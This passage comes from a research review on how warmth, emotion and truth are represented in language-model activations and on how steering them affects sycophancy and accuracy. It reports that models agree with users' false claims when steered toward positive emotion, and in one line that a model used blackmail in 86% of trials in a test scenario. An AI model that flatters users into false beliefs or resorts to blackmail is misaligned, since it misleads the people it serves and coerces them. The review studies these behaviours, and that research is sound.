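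This fits a link between positive emotion and flattery, but post-training changes many things at once, so the emotional shift may not have caused the bluntness. The earlier version also told both users the truth, only more softly. With the isolated user, the "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, but "weary" and "gloomy" had replaced "elated" in the later one. A model can apparently become more direct and somewhat less cheerful while staying loving, at least by this measure.

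### Emotion vectors in open models

Other researchers have repeated parts of the study on models with public weights and usually found the same valence pattern. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations with human valence ratings of 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Google's Gemma 4 E4B, close to Claude's 0.81. In *Gemotions*, a replication on the larger Gemma 4 31B, valence was the main axis at all 11 layers tested.

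However, this pattern varies between layers and models. With one set of stories, the valence correlation in Gemma 4 E4B had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42, so measuring it two-thirds of the way through the model, as Anthropic did, would have missed it. The valence direction also changed from layer to layer in both models that van der Ben and colleagues studied. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's method did not arrange emotions by valence in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although steering with emotion vectors still changed their behaviour.

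The closest test of the sycophancy result is an independent follow-up with Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The researcher steered both models with the average of the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud". Another model judged whether replies to false or questionable claims validated those claims, and whether the tone was warm, neutral or harsh. Sycophancy and warmth rose together in both models. Strongly subtracting the vector made Qwen harsher, as it had Claude, but Gemma never became harsh at any strength. The trade-off between sycophancy and harshness may therefore depend on the model.

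The same follow-up asked whether positive emotions increase sycophancy because they contain a wish to please. The researcher built another vector, c, from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. It lay well towards the positive end of the valence axis, so it overlapped with the positive-emotion vector. If p is the positive-emotion vector with length 1, the part of c that does not overlap with it is

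r = c − (c·p)p

Steering with c raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from 17% to 62% in Gemma. Steering with r did not raise it. In Qwen, the rate ended at about 18% and the replies stayed warm. When the researcher instead removed the people-pleasing part from the positive-emotion vector, the rest of the vector still raised sycophancy.

So a wish to please, as far as these stories capture it, doesn't seem to make happy models sycophantic. This counts against a simple version of this view, in which warmth triggers a separate drive to agree. The result would fit the shared-scale view about as well, because general positive feeling seems to be enough to make the model accept more claims. But r is only what remains of people-pleasing after removing everything it shares with happiness, and the removed part may be what contributes to sycophancy.

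Sun and colleagues found a different pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They derived separate axes for valence and arousal from a large set of emotion-labelled texts, then steered the model along each. Arousal affected sycophancy more consistently. On questions of political opinion, the model sided with the user 78% of the time without steering, 61% with arousal lowered and 84% with it raised by the same amount. Valence had mixed effects. On a survey about language technology, sycophancy fell from 97% to 91% when valence was lowered and to 85% when it was raised.

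This seems to conflict with the result for Claude, where adding "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The difference may be due to the tests, since Claude was responding freely to users with implausible beliefs, while Llama was choosing between two respectable opinions. Raising arousal also made Llama comply with far more harmful requests, so the arousal axis may control general compliance rather than agreement specifically.

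Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found a larger discrepancy in the same Llama model, though for preferences rather than sycophancy. Anthropic had asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. In Llama, "content" lowered them by 4.6 and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's link to preference and its steering effect was −0.96 in Llama, compared with +0.85 in Claude.

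Hong suggests that positive emotion made Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. The pattern was very regular, but the effects were tiny compared with the 689-point range of Llama's average ratings for different kinds of activity. Hong also steered a single layer, while Anthropic steered several. It is safer to say that Llama's preferences barely responded than that positive emotions have the opposite effect in it.

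*Gemotions* tested steering on a scenario in which the model can use blackmail. It did so in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. These differences are in the same direction as Anthropic's, but with 100 trials per condition they could be due to chance. Of these replications, only the follow-up on Qwen and Gemma repeated the sycophancy experiment with vectors like Anthropic's.

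### Sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits

Emotion might be only one part of what makes a warm speaker agree. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a sum of directions for personality traits, and that different sums produce different kinds. They take their traits from HEXACO, a model of personality with six broad dimensions, including agreeableness and extraversion. One of their proposed formulas is

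deferential agreement = flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

Jain and colleagues expect a combination of flexibility (a part of agreeableness), sentimentality (a part of emotionality) and inquisitiveness (a part of openness) to produce warm agreement for the sake of harmony. They expect another combination, social self-esteem plus patience minus modesty, to produce strategic flattery. If they are right, only some sycophancy comes from warmth, and no single "sycophancy direction" would cover both kinds.

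Their first measurements give limited support. They computed difference-of-means vectors for the six broad traits and for sycophancy in four small models, using 200 pairs of texts for each. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Two of those traits appear in the formula for deferential agreement, although the formula uses narrower traits not yet measured. Sycophancy was also similar to honesty-humility, which they attribute to modesty, but the formula for flattery subtracts modesty.

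The similarity to extraversion is still relevant to warmth, because extraversion in HEXACO includes liveliness and sociability, and sociability is one of the signals of warmth in the Oxford study's definition. But the texts used to extract the vectors may have shared an enthusiastic style, which could explain the similarity. Jain and colleagues had planned but not run the steering experiments that could show whether one trait affects the other.

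There is more behavioural evidence for agreeableness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* had 13 models play 275 characters, rated each character's agreeableness (trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy), and tested its sycophancy on 4,950 opinion prompts. The correlation between the two was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

Even so, playing an agreeable character usually made Llama less sycophantic than it was as a plain assistant. The plain assistant scored 0.36 for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, while the characters averaged 0.05. More than 99% of the characters, including nearly all the agreeable ones, scored lower than the plain assistant. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* suggests that an explicit character gives the model a stable role to follow. The scoring may also have missed some agreement, since it relied on keywords and characters can express agreement in unusual ways.

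### Agreement is not accuracy, and love is not a warm manner

The main gap in the evidence is that Anthropic measured sycophancy and harshness but not factual accuracy. The painting example involves a false belief, but nobody counted how many answers to ordinary factual questions changed when Claude became more loving. Sun and colleagues did test mathematics, and found that Llama's accuracy stayed within 1% of its normal level at steering strengths up to 0.10. This suggests that a slight emotional push needn't damage its reasoning, but the largest effects on sycophancy came at three times that strength.

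Sycophancy scores based on a model's wording can also exaggerate how much its position has changed. Kelkar and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 27B, in which a user writing as the philosopher John Locke argues that all knowledge comes from experience. Without steering, Gemma wrote that it was an honour to converse with him and broadly agreed. Steered with the Skeptic vector, it wrote that it "must respectfully disagree". But when it had to choose between two fixed answers to the same question, it chose the same one with and without steering.

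Another problem is that love is an emotion, while the Oxford study defines warmth as an impression that a reply makes on a reader. A loving parent, for example, can be curt. The "loving" vector came from stories about characters who feel love, so it may also encode intimacy, devotion or a sentimental style. Claude's reply about the paintings, which mentions mended hearts, seems more sentimental than what a friendly expert would write. In the follow-up on Qwen and Gemma, judges rated the steered replies as warmer, which makes the connection more plausible. However, the follow-up did not compare this steering with steering by a vector made from warm and cold replies.

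In an informal replication on Llama 3.3 70B, the emotions represented just before the reply matched the user's emotions much more closely than in Claude (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.11). A sad user might therefore strengthen Llama's own representation of sadness. This could contribute to the larger losses of accuracy that the Oxford study found in Llama models when users were sad, but it would be an effect of sadness rather than love.

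Shi and colleagues found that emotional wording can affect accuracy and agreement differently. Adding emotional context to questions lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 3 to 5 points in all three versions of Llama 3.1 8B they tested, including the original model without further training. Resistance to sycophancy improved slightly in two versions and from 0.055 to 0.133 in the third. Accuracy did not fall on every test, since the original model did 4 points better on MedQA. But the lower TriviaQA scores can't have come from a greater tendency to agree, because that tendency did not increase.

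How much steering against agreement reduces truthfulness can also depend on the prompt. Buchan found that steering Llama 3 8B away from agreement lowered its acceptance of well-known facts by 3% when it was prompted to act as a friend, but by 30% under a neutral prompt. The steering vector came from activations under the friendly prompt, so it may have suited that prompt better.

The warm models' errors on plain medical questions are also the hardest result for this view to explain, because the user has stated no opinion to agree with. Warmth might still cause errors by making a model less critical of its own first guess, just as the "loving" vector made Claude less critical of the user's. Researchers could test this by adding that vector while a model answers medical questions with no suggested answer. If accuracy fell, agreement with the user could not be the whole explanation.

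## Whether truth or warmth has a single direction at all

Comparing a warmth direction with a truth direction only makes sense if each property has a single direction. If truth spans several dimensions, one truth vector captures only part of it, and warmth might overlap with the part that vector misses. The single-direction assumption matters most to the shared-scale view, since a scale is a single line.

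### Why negation needs a second dimension

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, and that a plain difference of means identified truth directions better than other linear probes did.

But a probe trained on affirmative statements may fail on negated ones, such as "London is not the capital of France". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced such failures to a second dimension. Suppose that the model's activations vary along two perpendicular vectors, g and p:

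| Statement | True? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | g + p |
| London is the capital of France | no | −g − p |
| London is not the capital of France | yes | g − p |
| Paris is not the capital of France | no | −g + p |

*Truth is Universal* uses two directions, g and p, to classify statements as true or false. Only g tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The sign of p depends on whether a sentence pairs France with the right city, even if the sentence denies that pairing. A truth direction computed from affirmative statements therefore points along g + p, and one computed from negated statements points along g − p. The classifier, which uses both dimensions, separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

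Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. The affirmative direction ranked a true affirmative statement above a false one 98% of the time, but it usually reversed the order for negated statements, ranking the true one higher only 8% of the time. A direction combining the two raised that 8% to 95%.

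In the simple model above, the cosine between the two directions is

(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

so a value of −0.415 makes p about 1.6 times as long as g. In this small model, then, a truth direction taken from ordinary affirmative sentences mostly follows the pairing and not the truth. That matters for warm replies, because a gentle correction often contains a negation ("it isn't actually London"), which such a direction could score as false.

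This is evidence against a single direction for everything related to truth, but approval and belief could still share g. The Valence-Assent Axis doesn't show whether they do, because its truth tests used statements such as "a comes before b", for which g and p always agree.

### Cones of directions that change a yes to a no

*From Directions to Cones* used optimisation to search for further truth directions. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. The vectors had to be perpendicular to each other. Adding any one of them should make the model say "Yes" to a false statement, and removing it should make the model say "No" to a true one but barely change replies to unrelated instructions. A truth cone is the set of all mixtures of these vectors with weights of zero or more.

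The researchers then tested 64 random mixtures from each cone. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong, by the number of dimensions in the cone.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
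| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models have cones of at least five dimensions. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B fall and then rise again, so some failures in small models may come from the search rather than a lack of directions.

In Gemma 2 9B, only the first vector of each cone resembled the usual difference-of-means truth vector, with cosines between 0.12 and 0.23. The others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Random vectors would typically give about 0.02, so values this close to zero must come from the procedure and are not evidence about the model. A typical mixture from the five-dimensional cone has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the usual truth vector, yet such mixtures still changed 97% of answers. A warmth vector could therefore be nearly perpendicular to the usual truth vector and still affect what the model accepts.

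However, these cones may represent assent rather than truth. The search selected any vector that turned "No" into "Yes", and the models could only give those two answers, so a general signal for "yes" would pass every test. In that case, the result would suggest that the Valence-Assent Axis has more dimensions, but it wouldn't separate truth from approval. The same method found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews. If sentiment has one dimension and truth has five, they can't be the same signal, but failing to find a cone is weak evidence that sentiment doesn't have one.

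### How many dimensions truth takes up

One direction is still a good approximation for many purposes. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right from wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions in 11 models, and varied the number of dimensions each probe could use. Probes using one dimension scored between 0.72 and 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes used between two and eight dimensions, but scored only 0.02 to 0.07 higher. Adding more dimensions lowered the score because they contributed mostly noise.

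The researchers also looked for the dimensions that affect the verdict. In five models, they swapped part of a right answer's activation with the same part of a wrong answer's, and checked whether the predicted verdicts swapped too. This worked best with one to five dimensions. Steering Qwen2 7B against truth along a single direction raised its error rate from 56% to 61%. In the Oxford models, warm training raised errors on the same dataset by 8.4 points, so moving along one direction could in principle cause an increase of roughly that size, as the shared-scale view requires.

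Ying and colleagues found that broad and narrow truth directions coexist. They trained a probe on many kinds of truth and lying at once, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and so on. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each worked well across all the kinds. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked for only one kind of truth. Repeated removal can exaggerate the number of dimensions, because if one probe captures only part of a signal, the next can pick up the remainder.

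The general directions were good for detecting truth but not for making the model's answers more accurate. On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama 3.1 8B along the narrow directions improved the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along a general direction worsened them by about 7%. So a warmth vector that doesn't overlap with the best general truth probe might still disturb the narrow directions that affect answers on a subject such as medicine.

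### Known facts, unknown facts and mixtures

Vicidomini mainly asked how much of the truth signal lies along one direction, and whether this depends on what the model knows. The study covers 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, then found the direction that accounted for most of the differences across pairs. Vicidomini then compared this direction with an ordinary probe that could use the whole activation.

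Without the full stop, the average gap between the single axis and the full probe shrank from 0.094 to 0.016 across six models. The last word is then "star" in one sentence and "planet" in the other, so the activation there also encodes which word it is. The axis was partly separating the two words, which made truth look one-dimensional.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B with the full stop. CounterFact is a large collection of facts, many of them obscure, and this model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of them.

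| Material | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is nearly one-dimensional for facts the model knows and more spread out for facts it doesn't. The evidence is weak. The gap grows by only 0.011 between the first two rows, while the sampling error of a single score on 250 pairs is about 0.022. In the Llama models, and mostly in the Qwen ones, the gap is smaller where the model knows more, but in the Gemma and Granite pairs the model that knows more has the larger gap. Knowledge does clearly affect how well true and false statements separate.

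The jump to 0.203 is much stronger evidence that different material needs different directions. The cosine between the warmth and truth directions measured on capital cities may therefore be a poor guide to medical questions, where warm training did the most damage. To support the shared-scale view, researchers would have to find an overlap on the material where the errors occur.

### Changing warmth through one neuron

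The best case for a single warmth direction comes from Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*. They wanted to make a chatbot character, a "distant crush", more or less guarded by changing the activation of one MLP neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers with 9,216 such neurons each. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream, so changing one neuron's activation is the same as steering along one direction, w.

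To find the neuron, Chawla and Dhiman wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the guarded reply to "I made you a playlist" is "I might listen later, I guess", while in the eager reply the character is already listening. They ranked all the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two sets of replies, weighted by the length of w, and tested the top candidates. Neuron 7515 in layer 9 worked best.

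Three language models rated 27 replies per condition for interpersonal distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back). The average ratings were between 1.08 and 1.17 without steering. Steering the neuron to add a vector 30% as long as a typical activation raised them to between 2.58 and 2.96. The averages for three random neurons in the same layer were at most 2.00.

Steering the model toward warmth had much less effect. In conversations where the steering changed direction between messages, "warm" turns scored 1.39 to 1.55 for distance, compared with 1.52 to 1.65 for unsteered turns. The character was already friendly, so it had little room to become friendlier. The experiment mainly shows how to make this model colder, but the question about chatbots is about making them warmer.

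The human evidence is also thin. One reviewer compared steered replies with replies from the random-neuron condition without knowing which was which. Many pairs seemed about the same to the reviewer, and in the others the steered reply seemed more distant. Two colleagues reportedly agreed, but their individual responses are not available.

The effect also depended on the character prompt, which told the model it was Sam, a 27-year-old human texting a friend. On six ordinary assistant tasks without this prompt, the same push lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06 out of 5. So the neuron may affect how Sam treats a friend more than it affects warmth in general.

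Steering also reduced coherence in character from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6, and at stronger settings the replies became vaguer instead of colder. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, while the steered one did so in one of three, or two of three with a slightly stronger push. The other replies avoided the question ("Who cares about math"), and none gave a wrong number. This slightly favours separate directions, since the model became colder without giving a wrong answer. But the test used only one easy multiplication, and the comparison doesn't cover the warm direction.

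Finding one direction that works also doesn't rule out others. When Chawla and Dhiman added a second neuron from a public catalogue, this one associated with affection, Sam showed a different kind of warmth, becoming cute instead of guarded.

### Empathy in three parts

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences directly in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. They divided supportive replies into three parts: acknowledging a feeling, interpreting the person's situation, and asking questions to explore it. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they used online support conversations to compute a difference-of-means vector for each part.

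The three vectors pointed in different directions, whereas they would nearly coincide if empathy had a single direction. Acknowledging and exploring were almost perpendicular (cosines of 0.08 to 0.13), and interpreting pointed partly away from both (−0.25 to −0.32 with acknowledging, −0.45 to −0.53 with exploring). Steering one part also changed the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards exploration raised the exploration score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.23, perhaps because questions replaced sympathy.

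The three vectors also capture little of what changes when a prompt gives the model a persona. About 3% of the squared length of those changes lay in the space the vectors span, some 40 times what a random three-dimensional space would capture. Most of the personas were demographic or professional, such as "engineer", so much of the remaining change may have nothing to do with empathy.

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) offers weak evidence for a single direction. One probe detected empathy almost perfectly in three small models, but the test was so small that one in twenty random directions scored at least 0.857. Even a perfect probe would show only that one direction is enough to tell two sets of texts apart, and the texts could still differ in other ways.

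If warmth had several components, that would fit the view that it acts through agreement and emotion. Acknowledging feelings is close to the validation in the Oxford training text, and it might lead to agreement even if asking questions did not. Sycophancy also lacked a single direction in Llama, where the vectors for its factual and opinion forms were nearly perpendicular.

### How perpendicular averages can hide a shared dimension

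If warmth and truth each have several dimensions, comparing their average directions can miss a real overlap. Suppose that reassuring replies differ from cold ones by (1, 1, 0) and playful replies by (−1, 1, 0). Suppose also that true and false statements differ by (1, 0, 1) when affirmative and by (−1, 0, 1) when negated, much like g + p and g − p above. The averages are

warmth: (0, 1, 0)  truth: (0, 0, 1)

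and their cosine is 0. But reassurance has a cosine of 0.5 with the truth direction for affirmative statements and −0.5 with the one for negated statements. Making the model more reassuring would push affirmative statements towards "true" and negated ones towards "false". Warmth and truth share the first dimension, and averaging cancels it on both sides.

Principal angles between subspaces would reveal this. A subspace here is the set of all points reachable by combining a property's directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair already found, and so on. To compute them, put perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace in the columns of matrices A and B. The singular values of AᵀB, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space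 along its main directions, are the cosines of the angles. In the example, A contains the first and second axes and B the first and third, so

AᵀB = [1 0; 0 0]

The singular values are 1 and 0, and the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The zero angle is the shared dimension.

Two planes in three dimensions always share a line, so the result in the example was almost inevitable. In 4,096 dimensions, small random subspaces are almost perpendicular, but the smallest angle between them shrinks as the subspaces get larger. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore compares each measured angle with those of 1,000 random pairs of subspaces of the same sizes.

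Random subspaces may be too easy a comparison. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) measured the overlap between ten-dimensional subspaces as the average squared cosine of their principal angles, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Sentiment and depression overlapped by 0.34, as one might expect, but sentiment and political leaning still overlapped by 0.19. Random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 0.002 (10/4,096). Writing style may also contribute to overlap. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), subspaces for writing style were more alike across four subject areas than subspaces for personas were (0.80 against 0.51).

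None of these studies measured principal angles between warmth and truth. Ogasawara and colleagues found that activations for high sycophancy and low warmth still lay close together after they had made the sycophancy and warmth vectors perpendicular, which is a reason to measure those angles. The test would need two subspaces from the same model, one for warmth built from several kinds of warm reply and one for truth built from affirmative and negated statements on several subjects. If warmth were no closer to truth than an unrelated style such as formality is, the shared-scale view would lose its geometric support.

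If warmth were clearly closer, the next step would be to steer the model along the shared dimension alone while it answered medical questions in which the user suggested no answer. More wrong answers would be evidence for the shared scale. If accuracy on those questions didn't fall but the model accepted more of its users' false claims, the shared dimension would more likely represent agreement with the user.

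## Whether a measured overlap belongs to the model or to the test data

A direction computed from two sets of examples reflects everything that differs between them. If the warm examples are longer than the cold ones, and the true examples are longer than the false ones, the warmth and truth directions will overlap even in a model that represents the two properties separately. A measured overlap therefore supports the shared-scale view only if differences like these can't explain it.

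### How a third property creates or hides an overlap

Suppose a model has three perpendicular directions of length 1: w for warmth, t for truth and s for the number of words. Comparing warm with cold examples gives the vector w + as, and comparing true with false ones gives t + bs. Here a and b stand for how much the word count differs in each comparison. The cosine between the two vectors is

ab / (√(1 + a²) √(1 + b²))

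With a = b = 1, the measured cosine is 0.5, even though warmth and truth don't overlap. If the true examples are shorter (b = −1), it is −0.5. Word count can also hide a real overlap. If w and t have a cosine of 0.3, the numerator becomes 0.3 + ab, so the measured cosine is zero when a = 0.6 and b = −0.5.

Topic can have the same effect. In an experiment on ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. A vector computed from averages then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from such a vector brought the score to 0.583.

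The answer format can also distort a measured overlap. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task with two possible answers, "entailment" and "contradiction". When a model's mistakes fall mostly on one of the two, a contrast vector encodes a preference for an answer label along with the intended meaning. This resembles the objection that the Valence-Assent Axis might only signal that the model is about to answer "yes".

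The wording of the test data can also produce an overlap. Warm replies are likely to contain more positive words, fewer flat denials and more softening phrases than cold ones. If true and false answers also differ in these ways, the direction that separates them will overlap with the warmth direction for reasons unrelated to truth.

### Six surface cues in TruthfulQA

In TruthfulQA, true and false answers do differ in these ways. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited its newer version, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each of 790 questions. They gave a simple classifier six facts about each answer: how many negations it contains, whether it opens with one, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long those words are, and how varied they are. The classifier never saw the question or any activations.

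The classifier still labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its ranking score was 0.715, where chance is 0.5. Negation was the strongest cue. Removing the count of negations reduced accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single cue lowered it by less than one percentage point. Some of the link between negation and truth is legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. But a truth direction derived from these answers may partly be a direction for "no" and "not".

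This may also affect earlier results. On TruthfulQA, the weakest one-dimensional truth probe in *The Confidence Manifold* did only slightly better than these six cues, though the strongest did much better, so it must have detected something else as well.

Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether truth probes rely on the cues. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers with the cues reversed, so the false answers were longer and contained the negations and hedges. They trained probes on the activations of nine models, once with all 790 original pairs and once with 476 pairs chosen so that the six cues barely separated true from false. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of reversed pairs in which the probe picked the true answer.

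| Model | Trained on all pairs | Trained on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 45.0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 43.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 57.3 |

In the first three models, the original probe did worse than guessing, so it was tracking the cues more than the truth. Training on 476 random pairs did not help these three, which shows the improvement came from the cleaning. On naturally written answers, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine probes, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

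The cues could raise or lower the measured overlap between warmth and truthfulness. Correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and to contain more negation and hedging. The warm models in the Oxford study wrote shorter replies than the originals, so a probe that relied on these cues would score them as less truthful, though any extra hedging would raise their score. In HaluEval QA, another benchmark in the audit, the false answers are longer, averaging 11.2 words against 2.3 for the correct ones. Length alone could therefore make the same warmth vector overlap positively with a truth direction from one benchmark and negatively with one from the other.

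### Truth probes that follow instructions

Some confounds aren't visible in an answer's wording. A chatbot's training rewards true answers, so a true answer is usually also likely and consistent with the chatbot's instructions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked a model for simple sums with the answer in square brackets, to separate truth from compliance. For 7 + 6, the correct answer "(13)" breaks the instruction and the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine probes based on earlier research scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the wrong answer as truer. The ninth scored 0.956 but got every case backwards in a different test.

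They then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so a true answer meant disobeying them. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to separate truth from compliance. More impressively, it scored 0.976 at separating true from false answers when the prompt told the model to be someone like a flat-earther or a medieval physician, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe. But other confounds probably remain, because in Gemma 4 31B an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance but only 0.171 on the role-play test.

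This matters for warmth because "be warm" is an instruction. A probe that tracks compliance would give a blunt correction a lower truth score than a kind evasion, because only the evasion follows the instruction. Warmth would then seem to disturb the model's representation of truth.

### A good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering

Even with perfect examples, the overlap depends on whether the researchers want to detect a property or to change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between a typical probe and the difference of means:

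v(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference of means, Σ is a matrix describing the scatter within each group of examples, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction behaves like a probe. As λ grows, the scatter matters less and the direction approaches Δ.

A two-dimensional example shows how this changes the measured overlap even when the model and the statements stay the same. Suppose the means of true and false statements differ by (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second, and warmth lies along (0, 1). The cosine between warmth and the difference of means is 0.71. At λ = 0, the truth direction is proportional to (1, 0.01), and its cosine with warmth is 0.01. If λ equals the average variance, 50.5, the cosine is 0.32.

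Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on truthfulness with TruthfulQA and on sentiment with Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Since a stronger push changes more, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and property, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. Across ten layers in each model, the order was the same in 59 of 60 cases.

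For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. The gain therefore came largely from the choice of texts.

TruthfulQA's surface cues may explain some of the gap for truthfulness. Counting negations helps a probe identify the true answer, but pushing the model towards more negation won't necessarily help it choose that answer. Sadeghi and Becker used different answer lists from those in the audit, so the cues may be weaker in their data.

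They did not measure the overlap between their truthfulness and sentiment directions. A sound comparison of warmth and truth would report the warmth direction's cosine with both the truth probe and the difference of means for truth. The cosine with the probe shows how far added warmth would shift a monitor's reading, while the cosine with the difference of means is a better, though still weak, guide to the effects of steering.

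### Empathy that a probe can find but steering barely changes

The gap between reading a property and controlling it also appears for empathy, which is close to warmth. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two parts of empathy in text: resonance (responding to someone's feelings) and recognition (showing an understanding of their experience). For each part, Jisun computed a difference-of-means vector from 100 strongly and 100 weakly empathetic exchanges. Both parts were easy to detect in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, even after Jisun removed what a score based on the text alone could predict.

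Steering had a much smaller effect. A classifier rated the emotional response in each reply from 0 to 2. Adding the resonance vector raised this score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains are 26%, 8% and 4% of the difference in score between each model's unsteered replies to emotional and neutral messages. In Llama, the gain appeared only at a layer where the vector was more entangled with surface wording.

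Adding the recognition vector produced no measurable change, but the classifier may have missed a real one. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed, and the classifier could not reliably tell the two replies in each pair apart. Human ratings were also inconclusive, because in a calibration test six volunteers picked the intended reply in only 23 of 42 comparisons, close to chance.

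Reply length complicated the results again when Jisun removed the recognition direction from Gemma's activations. An AI judge's rating of understanding fell by 0.40 on a seven-point scale, but the replies also shrank from 100 words to 66. After adjustment for length, the fall was 0.13 and no longer significant. The classifier, which reads only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), still gave significantly lower scores after the same adjustment. The judge therefore seems to have rated short replies lower, but length doesn't explain the drop in the classifier's scores.

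The measured overlap can also depend on where the activations come from. The recognition vector comes from activations just before the model replies. Jisun computed another from the words of the model's replies, and the two vectors had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.20. A warmth vector from text the model reads may differ just as much from one based on text it writes, so the two could overlap differently with a truth vector.

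### Why a steering vector works on some inputs and not others

A steering vector that changes a model's behaviour on average may have no effect on many inputs, or the opposite effect. Braun (2025) investigated why in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, testing Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the steering vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two.

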